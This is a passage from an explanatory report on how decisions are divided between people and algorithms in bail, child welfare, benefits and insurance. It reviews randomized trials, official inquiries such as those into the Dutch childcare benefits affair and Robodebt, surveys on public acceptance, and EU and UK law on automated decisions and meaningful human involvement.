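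Clinicians left many red warnings unresolved at first, but this improved after Penda began coaching them and tracking their responses. Over time, clinicians with the tool also received fewer red warnings. They may have been learning to avoid the errors it flagged. The Polish study suggests the opposite effect, but neither study tested the same clinicians after permanently removing the AI.

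## Records and inquiries from courts, welfare offices and insurers

Screening programmes eventually learn of many cancers they missed when the women fall ill, but a court that keeps someone in jail before trial never learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Researchers call it the selective labels problem when a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Welfare offices and insurers have a similar gap in their records, since a wrongly refused claim may come to light only if the claimant appeals.

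### Why an override is hard to score

When a risk algorithm recommends releasing a defendant and the judge orders detention, the court's records don't show whether the override prevented a crime or jailed someone needlessly. When a judge releases someone whom the algorithm would detain, the outcome becomes known. But these defendants are a poor guide to the others whom the algorithm would detain, because the judge may have released them for reasons that aren't in the file.

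Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, show how little researchers can learn from such records alone. They assumed first that none of the detained defendants would have misbehaved if released, then that all of them would have. Between these extremes, the share of the 62 bail judges who did worse than an algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent. To narrow that range, researchers need some random variation in which judge hears a case or in what the judge sees.

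### A risk score shown to judges at random

A team including Kosuke Imai of Harvard ran a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of how risk scores affect judges' decisions in real criminal cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes it as the first such trial, to the team's knowledge. After an arrest, the judge chooses between a signature bond, which releases the person without a deposit, and cash bail, which the person must pay to get out. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

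Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. The judge saw the assessment in a random half of them. The percentages below are calculated from the team's counts.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Formula recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
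| Judge and formula disagreed | 30.1% | 24.5% |

Seeing the recommendation brought the judge's decisions somewhat closer to it, but the judge required cash bail about equally often.

To compare accuracy, the researchers counted a decision as right if the judge required cash bail from someone who would have committed a new crime on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who would not have. Nobody can observe all of these outcomes, but because the two halves were assigned at random, the difference in accuracy between them can still be measured. The following example uses invented numbers for two random groups of 1,000 people.

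| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 190 | 170 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 560 | 580 |
| Cash bail, outcome unknown | 250 | 250 |

Because the groups were random, about the same number of people in each, N, would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. The judge therefore required cash bail unnecessarily from N − 560 people without the score and N − 580 with it. Whatever N is, the judge made 20 fewer of these errors because of the score. The score also led to 20 fewer releases that resulted in a new crime, for a total of 40 fewer errors.

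In the real data, the score did not significantly change the judge's error rate, the number of unnecessary bail decisions or the number of releases followed by a new crime.

Nobody in the trial followed the formula automatically, so the researchers could only calculate upper and lower limits for how well it would have done alone. In the half without the score, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people against the formula's advice, and their behaviour is known. The judge also required cash bail from 89 people for whom the formula recommended a signature bond. The worst case for the formula assumes that all 89 would have committed a crime if given a signature bond, and the best case assumes that none would have.

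Even allowing for this uncertainty, the formula alone would have required cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did. Whether it was worse overall depends on how much each error matters. The judge was clearly better if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. At lower ratios, it is unclear from the data which was better. An earlier version of the study, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), puts the threshold for violent crime at 0.35, so on that measure the judge did better even if the two errors count equally. Llama 3, an openly available language model given the same facts as the formula, was also harsher than the judge.

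These are interim results from about 40 per cent of the trial's cases, in one county. The analysis also assumes that what the judge saw in one case did not affect decisions in the next, although a judge who often sees risk scores might start to weigh cases as the formula does, even when no score is provided. *Triage Score* (2026) applies a related method to a second randomized trial, in Utah.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

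The formula in Dane County recommended cash bail far more often than the judge required it, so some of its unnecessary bail recommendations may reflect a strict cut-off rather than a poor ranking of defendants by risk. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants.

One study covered 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it for any reason. They overrode 18 per cent of its recommendations overall, detaining 12 per cent of the defendants it would have released and releasing 54 per cent of those it would have detained.

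The rota assigned judges to cases roughly at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose that, among defendants with low risk scores, judges who release 80 per cent see 12 per cent of them misbehave, and judges who release 90 per cent see 13 per cent. Extending a straight line through these points suggests that 14 per cent would misbehave if judges released everyone in the group. Repeating this at different score cut-offs shows how the algorithm would have done at each judge's release rate.

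By this measure, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent of all judges chose their overrides no better than chance. On average, the judges' discretion added 2.4 percentage points to the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. But the other 10 per cent, about six judges, beat the algorithm, so human overrides could improve on it in a working court.

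The better and weaker judges used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way, but the better judges seemed to know which other information mattered. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

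A court would struggle to reserve overrides for the best judges, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify most of them reliably. The results depend on how well the straight lines predict outcomes at full release, although other estimation methods gave similar results.

Another assumption is that judges care only about missed court dates and new arrests. Under this city's law they were to consider nothing else, but judges elsewhere may have other legitimate aims. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that risk scores changed how judges sentenced offenders but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. The judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they had other goals.

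Recommendations can also influence judges without telling them anything new about a defendant. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases, possibly because judges expect less blame for a release that an algorithm recommended. Still, Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider literature in *Man and Machine* and concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

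### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

Discretion looks more useful in a study of the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Screeners decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 they began to see a score from 1 to 20, which software calculated from county records to estimate the risk of harm. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, a screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate the call.

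Because of a fault, the software misread some records, often as zeros, so some scores were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and checked what screeners had done. For calls that showed a score between 11 and 15, they found the following.

| Score on the screen | Calls investigated | Investigations that led to services |
|---|---|---|
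| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

Screeners did not simply follow the displayed number, or they would have investigated both groups equally often. But they did take the tool into account. Calls that deserved the highest risk rating led to an investigation 58 per cent of the time before the tool was introduced and 71 per cent afterwards.

Screeners were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all calls that the software flagged as needing a supervisor's approval to drop, and 57 per cent of those it flagged by mistake. The approval rule may have discouraged them from rejecting false alarms, whereas they could investigate low-scoring calls without approval.

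This is good evidence against letting the software decide alone, since its fault would then have left some high-risk children without an investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that screeners had heard the call and could look up the original records. They had also learned the job before the tool arrived, and staff who have always worked with a score might not do as well.

The screeners had an easier task than bail judges in one respect. They could find a misread record by opening the file, while a judge cannot look up whether a defendant will commit a crime. The study also used the corrected score as its main standard, though a correctly calculated score can still be a bad prediction, and nobody knows how many of the uninvestigated children needed help.

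### Inquiries into the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Studies of thousands of decisions can estimate how often discretion helps, but they are less useful for finding out why no one caught a particular wrong decision, or whether the rules that everyone followed were at fault. Inquiries can investigate these questions by interviewing officials and reading internal documents. However, governments usually hold inquiries only after something has gone badly wrong, so their reports cannot show how common such failures are.

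In the Netherlands, officials falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), and the affair brought down the government in 2021. A model that the benefits office used from 2013 to 2019 was part of the affair. The finance ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), describes how the model scored applications each month for the risk of errors and selected as many of the riskiest as staff had time to check manually.

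Only this selection was automatic. A member of staff, the human in the loop, decided each selected case without knowing the risk score or why the model had chosen the case. Staff checked the application against the law and asked the parent for documents if something seemed wrong. If the parent did not send them, or the office failed to record them properly, staff could wrongly cut the benefit. The law was also so strict that a small mistake could cost a family a large sum.

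Staff did not see the score, so they could not copy it, but they also could not notice that the selection was unfair. Until October 2018, the model for childcare benefits gave applicants without Dutch nationality a higher risk score, which the Dutch data protection authority later found unlawful and discriminatory. An employee who asked such a parent for a missing contract could follow the instructions exactly without knowing that the case had been selected partly because of the parent's nationality.

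The manual checks may also have made the model worse. The office used the results of these checks to train the model to recognise incorrect applications. If staff had cut a benefit only because the office had lost a document, the model could have learned to flag similar families.

A later official study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), found that the model had selected about 26,000 childcare applications and that staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of them. That could mean the model was good at finding errors, or that staff were too strict. The study did not check whether the individual decisions were right, but it compared how staff handled these cases with how they handled applications the office had selected because the benefit was large.

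| | Selected by the model | Selected for a large benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Applications examined | 600 | 600 |
| Office asked for information | 448 | 499 |
| Parent gave no reply or an incomplete one | 221 | 197 |
| Office then sent a reminder | 71 | 14 |

Staff sent few reminders to either group, and fewer to the families that the model had not selected. When they sent no reminder, they went straight to reducing or stopping the benefit. The study found no sign that staff treated the model's cases more harshly than others. The benefits office's own employees examined the files, although two outside professors checked the method and results.

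This suggests that the harshness came largely from the law and the manual procedure, while the model influenced who faced them. The model was also only one part of the affair. It selected more than 80,000 people for checks on childcare or rent benefits, and about 5,500 of them are officially recognised victims.

The model selected about 93,000 applications for the two benefits, and these led to 3,700 formal objections, or about 4 per cent. This low rate is weak evidence that the other decisions were right, because Amnesty International reports that parents who asked what was wrong with their applications often got no answer.

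### Robodebt and the averaging rule

Australia's Robodebt scheme automated a different step, the calculation of how much someone owed. The Department of Human Services used it to recover welfare overpayments going back to 2010–11, according to a summary of the official inquiry, APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The scheme did not use machine learning. It compared welfare records with tax records and often relied on a simple averaging rule:

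assumed income per fortnight = income in the tax records / fortnights covered

Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then studies for the other half and correctly reports no income while claiming benefits. The student's income averages $1,000 a fortnight over the year, so the rule makes it look as if they earned that much in every fortnight on benefits and hid it. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the method assumes stable earnings all year, which many people on benefits do not have.

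BTW Media describes a manual version of the scheme from 2015, an online one from 2016 and later versions in which staff did more. More staff involvement could not make the averages accurate, because an employee who applied the rule correctly would calculate the same wrong debt. To get the debt right, someone had to find out what the person had earned in each fortnight, and the scheme left much of that work to the people it accused.

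Some of them did get their debts overturned. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases, yet the scheme continued until 2019. The tribunal could correct the decisions that came before it, but the department kept using averaging for everyone else. The inquiry also found that the original proposal to cabinet was misleading and did not disclose the plan to use averaging, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine.

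The inquiry's final report in 2023 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", as Information Age reported. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* said the inquiry report's key message was that "there should have been a human in the loop". A human reviewer might have helped, given the time and authority to check real earnings. The Dutch affair shows that a person can decide every case and still pass on the errors if their job is only to apply a bad rule.

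### Lawsuits over insurers' denials of care

In the United States, courts are considering whether an insurer let an algorithm decide when to stop paying for patients' care. Families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth Group in November 2023 over nH Predict, a tool that forecasts how many days of care someone will need after leaving hospital. They allege that the tool overrode doctors' decisions, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, an article from the health-care publisher Becker's. In *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), they also argue that they paid premiums for a proper review of their claims and that UnitedHealth used the tool instead.

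The strongest allegation about the division of labour is that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm predicted. The health news site STAT reported this, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to each patient, employees had almost no room to disagree with the forecast, whatever their formal powers. They had more room if the target applied to the average across many patients.

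UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, also from Becker's, reports that a spokesperson for Optum, the part of the group that runs the tool, called it a guide to what help a patient may need and said that decisions follow federal criteria and the terms of the plan. In the *Joint Status Report* (2025), the company also reserves the arguments that federal Medicare law overrides the families' claims, that the families did not complete the required appeals and that they sued the wrong party.

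So far, the court has ruled on whether and how the case can go ahead. In February 2025, the judge let part of it proceed, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In March 2026, another judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records, including any that show whether it designed the tool to override doctors, Law360 reports. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until September 14 to submit expert evidence for a class action, which would also cover other patients. When UnitedHealth filed a revised defence on September 4, the court had neither decided whether the case could be a class action nor found that the tool caused anyone to lose care wrongly.

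The internal records could show how often employees departed from the forecast and what happened to those who did. They will be less useful for estimating how many patients the denials harmed because, as with detained defendants, nobody can observe the alternative outcome, which here is how a patient who went without care would have recovered with it.

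## Surveys and choice studies of who accepts which arrangement

The Dutch parents and the Australians on benefits had no say in how officials divided the work of judging them between people and software. Researchers have asked many people which divisions they would accept, and have occasionally watched them choose. The answers depend on whom they ask. Applicants and patients live with the decision, professionals have to work with the system, managers pay for it, and jurors may have to decide who was at fault.

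### People who live with the decision

Aoki, of the University of Tokyo, tested whether people trust an AI system in public services more when someone assures them that humans are still involved, according to the university's *青木尚美准教授の研究論文が学術誌『Computers in Human Behavior』に掲載されました* (2020). In the paper's title, Aoki calls this assurance important for public trust. However, a government can easily give such an assurance without saying how much the humans will check.

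Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked about the human role in more detail. They showed 1,919 US job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. They used a conjoint experiment, setting every feature at random so that they could measure the effect of each one separately. The AI either decided alone, screened applicants before a human chose among those who passed, or made suggestions to a human who decided. The systems wrongly rejected 10, 20 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants.

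| Change to the system | Rise in the chance that applicants chose it |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 points |
| AI screens and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| A human reviews rejections on request | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 points |
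| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 points |

Applicants therefore valued a human decision-maker about as much as preventing the wrongful rejection of one in five qualified applicants. They made little distinction between the two human roles, although the human never sees an applicant whom the AI screens out. They may have overlooked this, or cared mainly that a human made the final decision.

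Wang and colleagues also investigated why applicants value these safeguards. Applicants valued an appeal about the same at every error rate, and this was also true of the bias audit and the right to ask for a human from the start. If people wanted an appeal because it corrects mistakes, they should have valued it more when the system made more of them. Wang and colleagues see the result as consistent with people valuing fair procedures partly for their own sake. They acknowledge other explanations, such as applicants doubting that appeals would work in a system that made many mistakes. The safeguards also required nothing of applicants in the experiment, whereas a real appeal takes time.

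Having a human supervise an AI may increase acceptance less than having a human decide. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on loans in which adding a human supervisor did not make the process seem fairer. But *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes two studies in which applicants reacted better to the organisation when a human manager reviewed their case after an AI rejection.

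Horvath and colleagues asked people in Britain about AI that processes visas and parking permits. According to the University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*, human involvement made the systems more acceptable, but cost and accuracy seemed to matter more. This may be partly because a parking permit matters less than a job.

People seem to trust human-AI teams about as much as human workers. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey covering everyday life and work, average trust was 3.43 for human-AI teams, 3.41 for human workers and 3.02 for AI agents alone. About 88 per cent of participants described themselves as at least moderately knowledgeable about AI, so they may not be typical of the public.

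Patients may be warier. Reis and colleagues showed 1,276 US adults advertisements for imaginary family doctors. The advertisements either did not mention AI or said the doctor used it for diagnosis, treatment or administration. People rated the doctors from 1 to 5, according to HealthDay's *Survey reveals public has negative perceptions of physicians using AI* (2025). Medical Economics' *Patients trust physicians less when they mention AI, study shows* reports that every mention of AI lowered the ratings for competence, trustworthiness and empathy and made people less willing to book an appointment.

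Even administrative use of AI lowered the ratings, although a doctor who uses AI for paperwork still makes the diagnosis. This suggests that people were reacting partly to the mention of AI rather than to a particular division of labour. According to the University of Würzburg, the researchers say the reductions in trust may be small but can add up. They advise doctors to explain the benefits, such as more time for patients.

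### Professionals and the power to adjust

People who make forecasts often choose a human forecaster over a statistical algorithm, even though algorithms tend to be more accurate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who called this algorithm aversion, found that people were especially averse to an algorithm after seeing it perform and therefore make mistakes.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) then tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. In three studies, they paid participants for accurate forecasts and let them use either their own or those of an imperfect algorithm. The abstract reports that participants were considerably more likely to use the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and that they performed better as a result. Wang and colleagues note that this preference persisted even when the permitted changes were too small to improve the forecasts much, which suggests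 that people want some control, but not necessarily a lot.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested the idea with a different choice. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Switzerland, predicted how US high school students had ranked in a maths test. They could get estimates from an algorithm or another person. The researchers told them that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentile ranks on average, and selected almost identical estimates from the two. Some participants had to submit the estimates unchanged, and others could adjust them freely.

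| | No changes allowed | Changes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the algorithm over the person | 66% | 73% |
| Confidence in the submitted predictions, out of 100 | 41 | 48 |
| Average error, in percentile ranks | 17.4 | 18.0 |

Being able to adjust the algorithm's estimates made people more willing to use it and more confident, but slightly less accurate. They changed 63 per cent of the estimates, but they changed the least accurate quarter less often than the rest (60 against 64 per cent) and by smaller amounts. They had only the facts that the algorithm had used, so they could not know about exceptional circumstances like the professor's broken leg.

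The two studies reached opposite results on accuracy, probably because participants had different alternatives to the algorithm. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who refused the algorithm had to rely on their own forecasts. In the Swiss experiment, they got another person's estimates, which were as accurate as the algorithm's, so using the algorithm more could not improve accuracy.

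Suppose an algorithm has an average error of 17, people's adjustments raise it to 18, and people working alone have an average error of 20. If letting people adjust the algorithm's output raises its use from 40 to 75 per cent, the overall error falls from 18.8 to 18.5. If use rises only from 66 to 73 per cent, the overall error rises from 18.0 to 18.5. An employer therefore needs to know how many staff would refuse to use an algorithm they could not adjust.

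Few of these participants were professionals using a system at work. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) describe the opposite of algorithm aversion in *Algorithm appreciation*. In one of their experiments, 88 per cent of participants preferred an algorithm's recommendation to a person's. Citing the same paper, Sele and Chugunova suggest that experts might have relied less on the recommendations in their study than the participants did, and so been less accurate.

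### Managers and the 70/30 split

Haesevoets and colleagues (2021) asked managers how much weight people and machines should each have in managerial decisions. Acceptance rose as the human share increased to about 70 per cent, then levelled off. Managers wanted people to have the majority vote but did not want to exclude machines.

A percentage does not specify a division of labour, though, because a 30 per cent share could mean that software draws up a shortlist or that its score counts for 30 per cent of an average. In Donahue and colleagues' model, complementarity is impossible if a manager applies the same weights to every case. It would be more useful to ask managers which cases or steps they would give to the machine.

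### Jurors and the radiologist who disagreed

A doctor deciding whether to overrule an AI may also consider how a jury would judge the decision. Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge radiologists in imaginary malpractice cases. Participants blamed a radiologist more for missing an abnormality if the AI had detected it, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Bernstein warns that missing an abnormality the AI detected could be worse for the radiologist than missing it without AI.

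Mock jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable if the radiologist had agreed with the AI, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Telling them the AI's error rates also reduced perceived liability.

These reactions could discourage radiologists from overriding the AI when it is wrong. A radiologist may face a harsher jury for dismissing a true alarm but is unlikely to end up in court for correctly dismissing a false one. It may therefore be legally safest to follow alarms that are probably false.

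Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports a 2026 follow-up in which nearly 300 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a CT scan. Nearly 75 per cent found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. The mistake and the harm were the same in both versions.

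A hospital might therefore reduce its legal risk by requiring a second look, but this would take up some of the time that AI is supposed to save. AJMC (2026) cautions that the study can't predict real verdicts, and that a second look may not reduce liability when the AI also misses the abnormality.

### When job applicants could choose an AI interviewer

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, observed people applying for real customer service jobs in the Philippines, whereas participants in surveys and mock trials imagine a situation. Working with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits staff for other firms, they randomised about 67,000 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two.

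The AI identified itself as an AI and followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test before deciding whether to offer the job, and applicants knew this.

Of the applicants who made a choice, 78 per cent picked the AI interviewer. The share was 82 per cent among people applying remotely and 69 per cent among those who applied in person. Jabarian and Henkel think convenience may be a main reason, since the AI was available at any hour, including straight after the invitation. But 5 per cent of the AI-led interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI.

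This choice is consistent with the findings of Wang and colleagues. Their applicants wanted a human to make the hiring decision, and in the Philippines a human always did. The high share choosing AI shows that people will let it ask the questions, but it does not show whether they would let it reject them.

The applicants whom the researchers assigned to the AI also did better than those assigned to a human.

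| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Were still employed a month after starting | 4.62% | 5.42% |

Among applicants who accepted an offer, 60 per cent of the AI group stayed for at least a month, compared with 57 per cent of the other group. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add in a revised version that the workers hired were no less productive. These results suggest that leniency does not explain the extra recruits, even though recruiters scored AI interviews more highly than the interviews they had conducted themselves. If recruiters had been too lenient, the extra recruits should have been more likely to leave.

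The AI may have collected better information. Half of its interviews covered at least ten of the 14 topics on the company's list, compared with a quarter of those conducted by humans. As with detained defendants, though, nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. Jabarian also accepted an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study.

Recruiters had expected the AI to produce worse interviews, fewer offers and lower retention. Only 12 per cent thought AI would have a generally positive effect on them, compared with 47 per cent of the applicants surveyed. The recruiters had more reason to worry, because the AI was doing part of their job.

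The system's benefits for the company's managers were less clear. For successful remote applicants, the AI interview took place sooner, but recruiters then took a median of 6.7 days to reach a decision, compared with 2.6 days after their own interviews. The whole process took 22 days instead of 19, although that difference could be due to chance. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs about $2.48 at Philippine wages and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03, so the AI would not always save money.

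Other applicants have been less willing to do an AI interview. In the hiring experiments in *Better Together* (2025), only about 25 per cent of those invited completed one. The interview took 30 to 40 minutes, compared with a median of under ten in the Philippines. In one experiment it was also a step that the comparison group did not have to take. The low completion rate may therefore reflect the effort involved more than dislike of AI.

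Offering a choice can also harm some applicants. In the Philippines, those who chose the AI interviewer had slightly lower test scores than those who chose a human. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model by Jabarian and Reshidi, based on the same experiment, in which employers treat the choice as a sign of ability. In the model, weaker applicants do worse than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

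Behaviour is an imperfect measure of acceptance too, because people who need a job may put up with a system they consider wrong. On a five-point scale, the US job seekers rated their intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring at 3.24, but the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85.

### Whether accuracy figures change minds

Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, asked about 9,000 Americans to choose between decision-makers for bail or bank loans. For each decision-maker, respondents saw figures for crimes by released defendants or for loan defaults, and for how often white and minority people were wrongly detained or refused a loan. Respondents who chose between a human and an algorithm with equally good figures on average picked the human about 54 per cent of the time for bail and 52 per cent for loans.

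Better figures could outweigh this preference. On bail, an algorithm became as popular as a human if its crime rate was 8 percentage points lower and its other figures were the same. Respondents' prior beliefs still mattered. Those who thought real algorithms were both fairer and better at preventing crime than humans chose the algorithm 56 per cent of the time, while those who thought the reverse chose the human 63 per cent of the time.

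Respondents' stated priorities also did not predict their choices well. On bail, 26 per cent named fairness between racial groups as their top priority, and 20 per cent named avoiding wrongful detention. Yet closing a 20-point gap between the groups' wrongful detention rates affected their choices about as much as lowering both rates by 3 points. Respondents had to work out the gap themselves, which may have made it less noticeable.

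Reading an average error rate may affect people differently from watching an algorithm fail. Sele and Chugunova's participants knew that the algorithm was often wrong but never saw which estimates were wrong, and most still preferred it. In the original work on algorithm aversion, seeing an algorithm perform made people less willing to use it. Doctors could therefore stop trusting an algorithm after a few obvious mistakes, even if their hospital publishes good accuracy figures for it.

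The most popular arrangement is not always the most accurate. People generally want a human to decide with AI's help, but in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, that arrangement performed worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone. Popularity and good results can go together, as they did in the job interviews, and in MASAI a radiologist still read every scan. But Wang and colleagues estimate that a system in which a human decides and 30 per cent of qualified applicants are wrongly rejected would be about as popular as one in which an AI decides alone and wrongly rejects 10 per cent.

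Job seekers saw the error rates on screen, so they could make that trade-off knowingly. Sele and Chugunova's participants strongly favoured human monitoring of algorithms in important decisions, rating it 75 on average on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), but nobody had told them that human adjustments had made the predictions worse.

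## Laws that require a person to take part in a decision

Most job seekers in the hiring survey wanted a human to make the final decision, and some laws require something close to that. Data protection law in the EU and the UK restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone. The EU's AI Act requires companies to build certain systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. A firm that uses software to reject job applicants in the EU may have to comply with both.

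### Decisions based solely on automated processing

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automatic refusal of a loan is a typical example.

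Such a decision is allowed if a contract makes it necessary, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a clerk's click counted as human involvement, an organisation could easily avoid the article. The EU's data protection authorities therefore advised in 2018 that token involvement does not count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

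A person can meet that standard and still end up with the AI's suggestion, as the analysts in the farming trial usually did. If officials decided a benefit claim this way, Article 22 would probably not apply, because people had done real work on the claim. The claimant could not then contest the decision under Article 22, though other laws might give them that right.

### When a score already counts as the decision

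In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving their score from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked SCHUFA about the data behind it. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

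The EU court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer, continue or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The EU court also pointed out that SCHUFA's argument would leave applicants without an explanation of the formula, because the lender had never seen it and SCHUFA, having made no decision, would not have to explain it.

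A company therefore can't escape Article 22 just because someone else formally makes the final decision. But the court didn't specify how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. A high rate of agreement is ambiguous, since a clerk who checks every file may agree with an accurate score almost as often as one who checks nothing. The judgment is also less clear about organisations that both calculate the score and make the decision.

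### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026) describes the new approach as permission with safeguards, except where sensitive data is involved.

| Article | What it does |
|---|---|
| 22A | Defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement |
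| 22B | Generally bans such decisions if they are significant and use sensitive data |
| 22C | Requires safeguards for all other significant decisions of this kind |
| 22D | Lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement |

Employers in the UK can now let software reject job applicants by itself if the software uses no sensitive data and the required safeguards are in place. Employers must tell applicants about such decisions and, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, must also let them put their case, obtain meaningful human intervention and challenge the decision.

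The test in Article 22A is not entirely new. Leiu, in *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, uses the same phrase to explain what automated decision-making means. Article 22A adds an instruction to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. A reviewer who sees little besides a computed profile may therefore find it harder to show that their involvement was meaningful.

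Travers Smith's *UK data protection reforms take effect* explains that these rules do not apply to a decision if a human reviews it with discretion to alter it, rather than rubber-stamping it. An employer can grant that discretion in a job description, but the reviewer needs time and information to use it well. Unlike the child-welfare screeners in Pennsylvania, who could open the original records, a reviewer who sees only the score has little basis for deciding whether to alter the decision.

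For many decisions, the UK has in effect moved human involvement from before the decision to after it. The US job seekers in the survey by Wang and colleagues valued a human review on request only about half as much as having a human make the initial decision. Appeals also help only the people who use them, and few people appealed in the Dutch benefits affair.

### An official's duty to inquire

Common law, which judges develop through their rulings, also requires decision-makers in UK public bodies to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. This rule comes from Lord Diplock's speech in the Tameside case, reported in 1977. The education secretary had ordered a newly elected council to carry on with its predecessor's plan to end selective schooling, and the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against the minister.

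The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* applies this to councils that use AI. A council that can't explain where important data came from, or whether it was relevant and good enough, may struggle to defend its decision in court. For example, an official who refuses someone housing because of a risk score might have to show that they took reasonable steps to find out what the score was based on.

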